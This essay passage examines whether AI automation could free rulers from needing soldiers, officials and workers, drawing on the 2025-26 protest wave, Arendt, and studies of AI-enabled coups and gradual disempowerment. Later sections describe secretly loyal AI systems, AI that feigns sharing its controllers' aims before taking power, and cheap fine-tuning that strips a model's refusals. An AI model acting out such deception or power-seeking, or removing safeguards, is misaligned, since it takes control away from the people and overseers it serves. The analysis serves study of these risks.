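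In Nepal, police killed 19 people on the first day of protests in September 2025. On the second day, crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army helped ministers escape and then took charge of security. It is hard to say whether the army refused orders. It clearly didn't save Oli's government, but nobody has shown that he ordered it to fire and that it declined.

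Madagascar's protests began over water and electricity cuts. After more than two weeks, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit, announced that they would not shoot protesters and joined them. The unit had helped President Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009. Within days, Rajoelina had left the country and the unit's colonel had become president.

### Iran's death toll and the war that followed

The Iranian uprising started when traders in Tehran's bazaar closed their shops in late December 2025 as the currency collapsed. It spread across the country, and on 8 January the government cut off the internet. Most of the killing took place over the next two days.

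Estimates of the death toll differ by about a factor of ten. The government reported 3,117 deaths, including members of its own forces. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still checking thousands more. Press reports that relied on unnamed officials or leaked documents put the toll at 30,000 or higher. The blackout made independent counting very difficult, so the highest figures remain uncertain. Even the government's figure is more than twice the highest estimate for Bangladesh.

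The security forces kept firing, and the protests had largely ended by mid-January. On 28 February, about seven weeks after the worst of the killing, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Because this was a foreign attack, its effect on the regime can't count as a success for the uprising or as evidence of whether Iranian soldiers would have refused to fire on other Iranians.

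In February 1979 the Shah's army declared itself neutral, and Iran's monarchy collapsed. The Islamic Republic built the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force to protect the new system, and the Guards now own large businesses. Their commanders would lose far more if the Islamic Republic fell than the Shah's conscripts had to lose in 1979.

### What five cases can support

The army's conduct separates the rulers who fell from those who survived better than digital measures or the number of deaths do. All three governments that lost the army's protection fell, and both that kept it survived. Governments cut the internet in Myanmar, Bangladesh and Iran, but only Bangladesh's fell, even though its forces killed more people in the first months of protest than Myanmar's did.

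The armed forces' own interests may explain part of this. Myanmar's generals were defending their own rule, and the Revolutionary Guards were defending a state that had made them rich. Bangladesh's army could expect to keep its position under another government, and a massacre would have put at risk the money and prestige it earned from United Nations peacekeeping. This fits Chin and colleagues' argument that a force's dependence on the ruler matters more than its equipment. It also suggests that surveillance, however useful against organisers, had not replaced loyal troops in any of these countries.

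But with only five cases, the match could be chance. If three of the five governments had lost their armies' protection at random, and three had fallen at random, the two groups would match exactly one time in ten. The match also depends on counting Nepal as a case where the army withdrew its protection, which is easier to do knowing that the government fell. And the timing problem remains, since Bangladesh's generals may have held back because they could see that Hasina would fall.

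These five are also not a random sample. Chenoweth and Cebul describe other countries in the same wave of youth protests where security forces mostly obeyed orders. Moroccan forces arrested thousands of people, and Kenyan forces killed dozens in 2024 and dozens more in 2025. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. None of those governments fell. Adding these countries would strengthen the link between obedience and government survival, but would also make refusal look less common than it does among the five.

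A refusal to obey orders doesn't decide who governs afterwards. Bangladesh and Nepal both held elections in early 2026, while in Madagascar the soldiers who had refused to shoot took power. Egypt's army did something similar in 2013, when it removed an elected president during mass protests. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* blamed such outcomes on too much collusion between protesters and the security forces, and advised movements to win over several elite groups instead. A movement with allies in business, the courts and the civil service has more means of pressing the generals to leave than one that owes its victory to a single army unit.

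## The view that automation ends rulers' need for people

In Bangladesh, Madagascar and probably Nepal, the government fell after its soldiers stopped protecting it. A ruler whose soldiers were machines would not face that danger. Some writers argue that AI could free rulers from needing people to fight, work, pay taxes or run ministries. Noncooperation would then fail however well a movement organised, because people would no longer be withholding anything the ruler needed.

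### Arendt's exception

Arendt set out the military part of this argument in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay that became the book *On Violence* (1970). She used "power" for what people have when they act together, so power grows with their number. Violence depends on weapons and, up to a point, doesn't require numbers. She thought improved weapons made hardly any difference to revolutions, because governments had always been much better armed than their subjects. The outcome depended on whether soldiers and police would use their weapons. In the Hungarian Revolution, weapons changed hands within hours once the troops stopped obeying. In France in 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals and, by her account, won their support with concessions because orders would not have been enough.

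Arendt wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers, and slave owners, outnumbered by their slaves, relied on one another. She allowed one exception. Robot soldiers would remove the human factor and might permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased" (the book's wording, quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). The exception follows from her theory because robot soldiers, unlike better rifles, would replace the person who decides whether to fire.

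But robot soldiers alone would not free a ruler from depending on people. Arendt also wrote that violence can destroy power but never create it. She thought Soviet officials eased Stalin's terror because they saw that it would lead to "a paralysis of the whole country" rather than a revolt. Robot soldiers would not have prevented that paralysis, because people still had to run the factories. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, credits Arendt with seeing how AI and drones would help authoritarian governments, but the sentence he quotes is only about soldiers.

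The prediction has also been wrong before. Arendt quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. More than half a century later, all five governments that faced the recent uprisings still relied on human soldiers and police.

### Three arguments from 2025

Recent writers extend the argument to machines that can replace other workers as well as soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep a state working in their interest both explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, though it is easy to overlook because nobody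 has seen a state without it. They expect governments to replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with rival states. People's influence would then fade without anyone plotting it and without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies have two incentives to look after people. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power. If AI brought in the money and defended the government, both incentives would disappear. The title is a play on the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals.

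*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a deliberate seizure of power by one person or a small group. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. "Singularly loyal" AI systems, which obey one person or a few, could replace all of them. Even the people who helped the new ruler take power could then lose their positions to AI.

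The three works describe different routes to power, but they agree that noncooperation would achieve nothing against a ruler who depended on nobody, however many people disobeyed. This follows from Sharp's own reasoning, so the argument accepts his theory and departs only from La Boétie's factual claim that a tyrant must get his eyes and arms from the people he rules.

### Replacing workers and taxpayers

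Davidson and colleagues expect that after an AI-enabled coup, robots that can do manual work and AI that outperforms top human experts could replace strikers. They estimate that by 2030 one company could run between a million and ten billion human-level AI workers around the clock. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs. They also cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1.

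Automation would probably weaken some strikers much earlier than others. The Salvadoran strike of 1944 closed banks, schools, shops and a railway. AI could keep a bank's accounts long before robots could repair railway track or restock shops. Drago and Laine expect robots to lag behind AI that does office work. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* similarly predicts that middle-class workers will be replaced earlier, because their high salaries give companies more reason to replace them. For a time, an electricians' strike might still hurt a government that could ignore a strike by accountants.

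Workers' leverage could rise before it disappears. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If wages reflect how much employers need the remaining workers, a strike by those workers might be unusually effective while wages are rising. A movement that judged its prospects from that period would be too optimistic about its leverage after wages collapse.

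A tax strike would lose its force if governments relied on taxes from AI companies, but they don't yet. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. They suggest tracking this share to see whether their prediction is coming true.

Measures to protect people from unemployment could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues note that if citizens lived mainly on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them. Workers who strike lose wages, but they also deprive their employer of labor. People who live on state payments have no labor to withhold, and the government can stop the payments if they protest.

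Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that people would still have influence as consumers, and recommends boycotting technology companies that help governments suppress dissent. This could work for now, since consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues. But most consumers get their money from wages. If wages disappeared, boycotts would hurt companies less, especially those that sold mainly to governments and to one another.

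### Replacing soldiers and police

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints because, unlike soldiers, they have no relatives among the protesters and no reason to worry about who will soon be in power.

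Automation also reduces the number of people whose loyalty a ruler has to keep. An article in Lawfare points out that a largely automated police force would need far fewer officers, so a commander would have fewer people to win over. In the extreme case, one person could control the whole force. A small force is easier to pay well, and a ruler can more easily fill it with relatives, as Saddam Hussein did with his Special Republican Guard.

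Drago and Laine give a historical example of weapons changing how many people a ruler needed. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite held most of the power. Iron later allowed states to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more widely spread. By this reasoning, a state that can fight with machines has less need to keep ordinary men on its side.

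Automation would also weaken an older defence of Sharp's theory, which holds that an invader who wants nothing from the people it conquers still relies on its own soldiers and settlers. An invader with an automated army and workforce would depend on neither its own people nor the people it conquers.

Davidson and colleagues think that competition would push armies to deploy military robots quickly, even though the robots might let one person seize power, and that the danger of a coup would seem theoretical next to a threat from abroad. One of their scenarios doesn't require anyone to build robots for a coup. Officials train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

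Automating part of an army might be enough to take power. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But such small coups succeed because the rest of the army doesn't intervene, so they still depend on other people's passivity. A force large enough to seize a capital by surprise may also be far too small to control a country that resists.

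Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. With an automated army, a coup would need fewer people's cooperation, but the army's software could also restrict who may give which orders more strictly than custom restrains human officers. They don't know which effect would be larger. Such strict controls would help an established ruler against rivals, so they would do little to help a movement trying to remove him.

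### How many defections machines could offset

A simple model shows how partial automation could change the effect of defections. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any country. Let *m* be the share of a regime's coercive capacity that machines supply, and *r* the share of the total that the regime needs to survive. Human forces supply the other 1 − *m*. If a fraction *d* of the human forces defect, the regime keeps

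*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*).

It falls when this is less than *r*, which happens when

*d* > (1 − *r*) / (1 − *m*).

| Capacity that machines supply (*m*) | Share of human forces that must defect if *r* is 60% | Share that must defect if *r* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 40% | more than 20% |
| 20% | more than 50% | more than 25% |
| 40% | more than 67% | more than 33% |
| 60% | impossible | more than 50% |
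| 80% | impossible | impossible |

When *r* is 60 percent, replacing the first fifth of the regime's capacity with machines raises the required share of defectors by only 10 percentage points, while replacing the next fifth raises it by 17. Once machines supply 60 percent, the regime survives even if every soldier and police officer defects. People could therefore lose this leverage quickly after it had seemed mostly intact for a long time.

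A larger movement could partly offset automation. If protests spread to more cities, the regime may need more of its forces to survive, which raises *r*. Raising *r* from 60 to 80 percent halves the share of human forces that must defect if machines supply less than 60 percent of the forces, and makes a successful defection possible again if they supply exactly 60 percent. The number of protesters would still matter in a partly automated state, but no number would be enough if the machines could handle any crowd by themselves.

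Officers may also stop refusing before refusal becomes useless. If the officer in the earlier example, who thinks his cousin is in the crowd, knows that machines can put down the protest without him, he may put the ruler's chance of survival close to 100 percent. He then refuses only if his reluctance to shoot outweighs the whole punishment for refusing. In that example his reluctance is 4 and the punishment is 10, so he obeys.

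The model treats coercive capacity as a single quantity, though nobody can measure it that way, and leaves out the possibility that soldiers who defect might attack the machines or bring their weapons to the other side. In the model, *m* includes only machines that work without people. A drone with a human pilot belongs in the human share because the pilot can refuse to fly it, so a government could own thousands of drones and still have a low *m*.

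### Officials who stay in post but can't refuse

A ruler may be able to stop officials from resisting without replacing them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. An official who disapproves of a policy can delay it or leak it to a journalist. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be in separate systems. A leader can then find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal.

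Monitoring of officials would take effect sooner than full automation, because people would keep doing the work. The ruler would still depend on his officials as a group, but each one would find it harder to refuse orders without being caught alone. Under such monitoring, the police commanders in Belgrade in 2000 might not have kept their plans secret.

False alarms are also less of a problem when a ruler screens officials than when he searches the whole population, provided that disloyal officials make up a larger share of officials than dissident organisers do of the population. He can also tolerate mistakes about officials, since he can move a suspect to a harmless job without arresting her. But a purge that catches many loyal officials could frighten the rest into turning against him.

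AI could also take over decisions now left to officials' judgement. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) identify this as one way artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could turn a free society into a "despotic Leviathan". Officials often soften a harsh rule by deciding when not to enforce it. Governments also leave many legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff, as Davidson and colleagues point out, so cheap AI labour could make existing laws much more oppressive.

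Governments have started to automate office work, but on a small scale compared with what the argument requires. Transcend (2026) reports that the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work a year after losing nearly 40 percent of its staff. At about 1,800 hours a year per worker, that equals the work of roughly 560 people.

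### Why acceptance might matter less

Sharp thought rulers also needed people to accept their right to command. AI might help a ruler win that acceptance by tailoring propaganda to every taste and conversing with each citizen. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. Automation would also make disbelief less dangerous to a ruler, because one who has no human soldiers and lives on taxes from AI companies can survive the public's contempt. The argument therefore doesn't depend on people believing the propaganda.

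Arendt thought Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler, and that Britain had good reasons for restraint. One was the fear that ruling India by violence would eventually affect how Britain itself was governed. This kind of restraint comes from a ruler's need to keep the trust of at least some people, so it could be lost if automation ended that need. A ruler who needed nobody's trust could still choose restraint, perhaps out of concern for his reputation, but a movement could not count on it.

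### A ruler, a small group or AI systems in control

An established ruler who automates his government gives people the most time to respond. He already has an army and a civil service, and he can't replace them all at once. Until he does, he needs generals to accept the machines, engineers to build them and judges or legislators to permit them. All of these people can refuse, although they may find it difficult to keep refusing. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, officials resign in protest when a president replaces staff with loyal AI. The president goes ahead anyway, and each resignation leaves one fewer person inside the government to resist him.

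A small group that seizes power with AI might give people almost no warning. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They describe how the head of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to him. Each generation of systems would then design the next to share that loyalty, until an army bought machines that secretly obeyed him. A movement can't organise against a plot it doesn't know about, and by the time the group declared itself in charge, it might already have the machines it needed to survive a general strike.

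The group could be small because AI would do much of the work. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model reduces the number of people needed for targeted political disruption. The post doesn't show that disruption is enough to take over a country. A small group that disabled a government's communications would still have to govern afterwards, and unlike an established ruler, it would start without its own army or civil service. Bullock and colleagues suggest that private groups with powerful AI could instead weaken the state's authority without replacing it.

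If AI systems themselves held power, a movement might have no person to win over. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen after a human coup, if the plotters relied on AI that only pretended to share their aims and later took power from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, in which people keep voting and politicians keep their titles, but AI systems write the laws and advise on and carry out every decision. No official could change course without relying on machines that nobody fully understood. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of government, because nobody is left to answer for what is done.

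None of Sharp's four ways of winning would clearly work against AI systems in control. Conversion requires an opponent who can change its mind, and people may not know whether an AI system can. Accommodation requires an opponent that would lose more by holding out than by yielding, but a strike would do little harm to these systems if they didn't use human labour. Nonviolent coercion also depends on the opponent needing that labour. Disintegration happens when a regime's own members abandon it, which could happen here only if some of the AI systems did so.

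These differences affect when noncooperation could work. People might still succeed against a ruler or a small group if they acted before the machines could replace them. To resist a gradual loss of control to AI, they would first have to recognise what was happening, and there might be no single event that made it clear when to strike.

### What the argument assumes

In full, the argument requires machines that can do nearly everything a ruler needs, including building, repairing and powering other machines. If he still needs 500 engineers to keep them running, he depends heavily on those engineers even though he no longer needs the public. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the dangers they describe require AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025. Some parts of the argument require less automation, however. Machines could defeat a mutiny while people still did most of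 the country's work, and monitoring could silence officials who kept their jobs.

Governments would also have to put these machines in their armies, police forces and ministries before anyone stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between states makes this likely, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful about preventing coups. They recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of these systems to seize power, and they believe such measures could make the risk very low. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse can be avoided, and they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

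A ruler who relies on machines also needs them to obey him. If they refused illegal orders, he would face a new kind of defection. He might also lose power if rivals could hack them or if they pursued aims of their own, though the public would not necessarily regain it.

The concentration of AI matters more for the risk of a coup than for the intelligence curse. Davidson and colleagues consider a coup much more likely if one project is far ahead of the others. Drago and Laine expect several powerful states and companies to remain, but don't think this would protect people. Competition between rulers helps the public only if the public has something they compete for, and a country that spent its AI revenue on supporting its citizens could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

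They also consider whether the threat of revolt could still force an autocrat to provide for his people, as it has in some oil monarchies. They doubt it, because he could withdraw concessions once the danger passed, and because AI would help him find opponents early and drones would help him defeat an armed uprising. Their claim that he could find nearly every serious threat is stronger than the evidence on surveillance supports, since protests continue even in China.

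Finally, a ruler who does not need people may still treat them well. Drago and Laine predict neglect because they expect rulers to follow their incentives. A ruler who ignored those incentives might share enough of his wealth to leave people better off than they are now, but if he changed his mind, they could not make him reconsider by striking.

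## The view that rulers with AI will still need cooperation

Some writers accept that strikes and mutinies could not hurt a ruler who needed nobody, but doubt that AI is about to produce such a ruler. They argue that AI changes which people a ruler depends on, but that he would still need people to make arrests, maintain the software and keep the machines running.

### The last-mile problem

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Lian (2026) grants that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance. But he argues that they still need people to carry out enforcement, such as arrests, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title borrows delivery companies' term for the final stretch to a customer's door, which is often the most expensive part of the journey. Lian's earlier work with Anastasopoulos concerned errors in prediction,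 whereas the last-mile problem would remain even if every prediction were right.

Shirking is probably the most common of these failures. An officer with orders to visit twelve families in an evening might visit four and report twelve. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes Han Zhang's research on this problem. Dictators have relied on "street-level agents", such as local police and neighbourhood grid workers, to act on what surveillance reveals, but could barely observe whether these agents patrolled and reported. Zhang calls his framework a "two-layer panopticon", with one layer of surveillance for citizens and another for the agents. Tracking an officer's phone would catch him if he stayed at home, but it would do less to stop an officer who refuses openly in front of a crowd, since he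 isn't hiding anything.

Better surveillance can also give enforcers more to do. If cameras find ten times as many offenders, the police must make ten times as many visits or let most offenders go. Lian expects the burdens on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways, and Iran's failure to enforce its dress code with cameras fits that expectation.

However, some punishments don't need anyone to carry them out in person. A red phone pass, like those in Henan, can stop someone from travelling, and a government could freeze a bank account or cancel a train ticket just as easily. These penalties work on known individuals who need something that the government's computers control, but they can't clear a square or make a striker go back to work. Lian's argument is therefore stronger for mass uprisings than for the everyday control that might prevent them.

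*El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), the Spanish version of Weber's article, predicts that Chinese robots will go from merely supporting human police to detaining dissidents themselves. According to Weber, the Communist Party wants a surveillance state "staffed" by AI working through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, but the present one is corrupt and costly and takes a lot of human effort to run. He expects AI to make the Party less reliant on human police, but thinks the unpredictability of China's people will remain its weak point, especially when officials blunder and cause economic distress.

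### Monitoring subordinates and replacing them

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier looked at the problem from the ruler's side in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) summarises their argument. A dictator needs capable subordinates, but the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore usually preferred loyal people to talented ones and accepted the bad government that resulted. AI seems to let them avoid this trade-off by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them.

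Their main example of monitoring is a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for nepotism or embezzlement. It didn't rely on informants, who have interests of their own. But the officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to abandon it in 2019. A ruler who monitors his officials still needs them, at least as a group, to accept the monitoring.

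One retreat by local governments is weak evidence that officials can generally defeat surveillance. Zero Trust targeted corruption, so many officials had the same reason to oppose it. A system that targeted only disloyalty would threaten fewer of them, and loyal officials might welcome it. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and autocracies and expects monitoring to succeed unless new laws protect civil servants. An autocrat is unlikely to pass such laws.

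AI has gone furthest in replacing people in work done on a screen. In the early days of China's internet, human reviewers did most of the censoring. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that this became impossible as the number of users grew to 1.05 billion by 2023, and that platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted AI tools that scan text, photos and videos in real time. In Russia, the head of the state broadcaster RT, Margarita Simonyan, has said that some of its anchors aren't real people, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Such anchors also won't protest on air. Gunitsky recalls that Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

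Governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are targets, and officials who announce them have reasons to exaggerate. A government could also meet such a target by automating routine paperwork, without replacing any police officers.

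### The engineers as a new palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier expect a ruler who replaces his officials with AI to come to depend on the engineers and data scientists who build, maintain and retrain it. They call them "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and by the second century was auctioning off the empire. The ruler can't judge such technical work himself, so the engineers can decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them without him or anyone close to him noticing.

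Gunitsky gives the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening, while a future ruler in that position would rely on software to sort intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebel could delay the alerts by a few hours, or make the recognition system fail when the rebel needed it to.

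No ruler has yet fallen this way, but Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that the government takes the dependence seriously. When IT specialists began to leave after February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It spared them again when it mobilised men for the war seven months later. Gunitsky argues that Russia did this because a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep them all. But Russia also needed programmers for its ordinary economy, and that alone would have been enough reason to keep them.

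A ruler can also set engineers against one another. Two teams that don't know each other could each run a system that checks the other's alerts, much as some rulers split their armies into rival forces. As AI gets better at reading code, the ruler may be able to use it to look for sabotage, but he would then have to trust whoever supplies it.

### Companies and foreign suppliers

Many of the engineers a ruler would need don't work for the government. Even in China, private companies build the leading models, and *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, describes how the Party hires corporations to watch public opinion and spot trouble before it spreads. In 2021, the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, said it wanted to be the "central operating system" of the US government (quoted in Veitch, *Algorithmic A-Legality*, 2025). A company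 in that position could refuse a government more effectively than any single official, though it would lose a very large customer.

Most autocracies can't build the best AI systems and will have to rent them. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. Gunitsky points out that a ruler who relies on American companies depends partly on Washington, which has already shown that it can withdraw access. In June 2026 an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June.

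Foreign helpers may suit a ruler who fears his own people more than he fears the US government. Byzantine emperors had the foreign Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign engineers, like foreign soldiers, are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. A ruler who worries about losing access to a foreign company's AI can instead download a freely available model, which nobody can switch off from abroad. It may be less capable, and he still needs chips and people to run it.

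### Chips, electricity and repair

AI also depends on a lot of physical work. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. People have to run the power stations, mend the grid, replace pumps and cables in the data centre, and build and service any robots. Strikes by some of these groups would hurt the ruler sooner than strikes by others.

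| What automated rule needs | Who could withhold it | Roughly how soon a ruler would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a rented foreign model | The supplier or its government | At once |
| Electricity | Power-station and grid workers | Days, once backup fuel ran out |
| Software repairs | Engineers | Hours to months, depending on the fault |
| Replacement of failed parts | Data-centre technicians | Weeks to years |
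| New chips | Manufacturers, mostly abroad | Years |

These times are rough guesses, but data from Meta give some idea of how long chips last. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's report on training a large language model, describes 54 days of work on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Engineers traced 148 of these interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had disabled one chip for good, the yearly loss would be

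220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9 percent.

At that rate, half the chips in a data centre that nobody repaired would still work after seven years. Some of the faults were probably temporary, so the chips might last longer, although a failure in the cooling or power supply could stop everything much sooner. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human help. A ruler with a stock of chips could therefore withstand an embargo or a technicians' strike for years, but a strike in the power stations might defeat him in a week. He would have good reason to automate the power stations first, or to post soldiers in them.

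Robots have so far taken over only a small part of this work. They do best in places designed around them, and even there they mostly work alongside people. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses, when it employed about one and a half million people. Repairing a flooded substation or a broken cooling pipe is much less predictable than moving shelves.

Forecasts of how long people will remain necessary vary widely. Gunitsky assumes that AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they would soon be fully autonomous. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able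 to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects how the questions were worded. Since then, AI has also advanced much faster than most forecasters expected.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who have also studied AI-enabled coups, expect a much faster change. They think AI would first direct human workers, and robots would then replace those workers. Once robots did all the physical work, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. If they are right, rulers might need people's physical labor, which protects people now, for only a few years after AI masters office work. During the first stage, electricians and mechanics would still have great leverage, but to strike, they would have to defy the system that gave them their daily instructions.

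### AI that refuses

If machines replace soldiers and officials, they might also refuse orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. Anthropic proposes this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company tries to train into them. The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is meant to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

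A related paper, *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, warns of "AI henchmen" that would carry out any order, and argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. Veitch, a legal scholar, doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter it, but this proposal relies on training instead. Its weakness is that autocrats write the laws. Martínez had declared martial law in El Salvador by the time crowds gathered in 1944, so a law-abiding AI might have helped clear the streets. Law-following AI would do more to stop a coup in a constitutional democracy than to bring down an established dictator. Anthropic's standard could also apply to an established dictator, but only if people trust the AI to judge who is legitimate.

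The main objection to both proposals is that whoever controls an AI's training can train it to stop refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests with obedient answers, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with harmful requests it would have refused before. Developers have since improved their checks on what customers may train a model to do, but those checks can't stop someone who has the model on his own computers.

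Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to use deception or sabotage to resist retraining. There is good reason for this, because an AI that fought its developers would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But it means that Anthropic, or a government that had taken it over, could train the refusal away. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-use models, and the company says it has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

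Refusal by AI is therefore most useful against people who use a model without controlling its training, such as an official who rents access to one and wants help with a coup. It may only delay someone who controls the training. That person has to find engineers willing to retrain the model, and they can refuse or warn others. This protection would disappear if AI could do the retraining itself.

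Machines would also refuse in a different pattern from people. In a human army, thousands of soldiers each decide whether to obey, and the first refusals make later ones safer. If one model controls every weapon, the whole force may refuse at once, and purging a few officers could not prevent it. But a single successful change to the model would make the whole force obey. A soldier can also see the crowd he is about to shoot, while a system that only sorts photographs or schedules trucks may receive no information about what its work is for.

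Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that over the past year AI systems have increasingly hacked other systems on their own and without malice. This makes them unreliable enforcers, but no more likely to spare a crowd.

### Refusal by a few in place of refusal by many

Mass noncooperation could stop working even if Lian, Gunitsky and Schneier are right that every ruler will need some people for decades. If a ruler needs only 500 engineers, a general strike by everyone else does him little harm, while the engineers can stop his government by themselves. Small workforces have had this kind of power before, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978, though a national oil industry employs far more than 500 people.

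How much power the engineers have depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. If he employs *N* interchangeable engineers and needs only *n* of them, a strike stops him when the share who refuse is greater than

1 − *n* / *N*.

If a ruler has 5,000 engineers and needs only 500, more than 90 percent must refuse before he runs short. Keeping a large pool of programmers therefore also protects him against a strike. If he has exactly 500, each doing a job nobody else understands, he needs every one of them. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument works best for this second kind of government, which a sensible ruler would try to avoid.

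A small group is also cheaper to keep loyal. A billion dollars split among a million soldiers, police officers and officials is $1,000 each, but split among 500 engineers it is $2 million each. The ruler can also watch 500 people closely and threaten their families. But 500 people can all know one another, so they can plan a refusal more easily than a million strangers can, provided the ruler doesn't read their messages.

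The comparison with the Praetorian Guard is more encouraging for the ruler's rivals than for the public. The guard removed emperors and chose new ones, but it didn't give Romans control over their government. Engineers who switch off a ruler's cameras as part of a deal with a challenger will presumably switch them back on once the challenger takes power.

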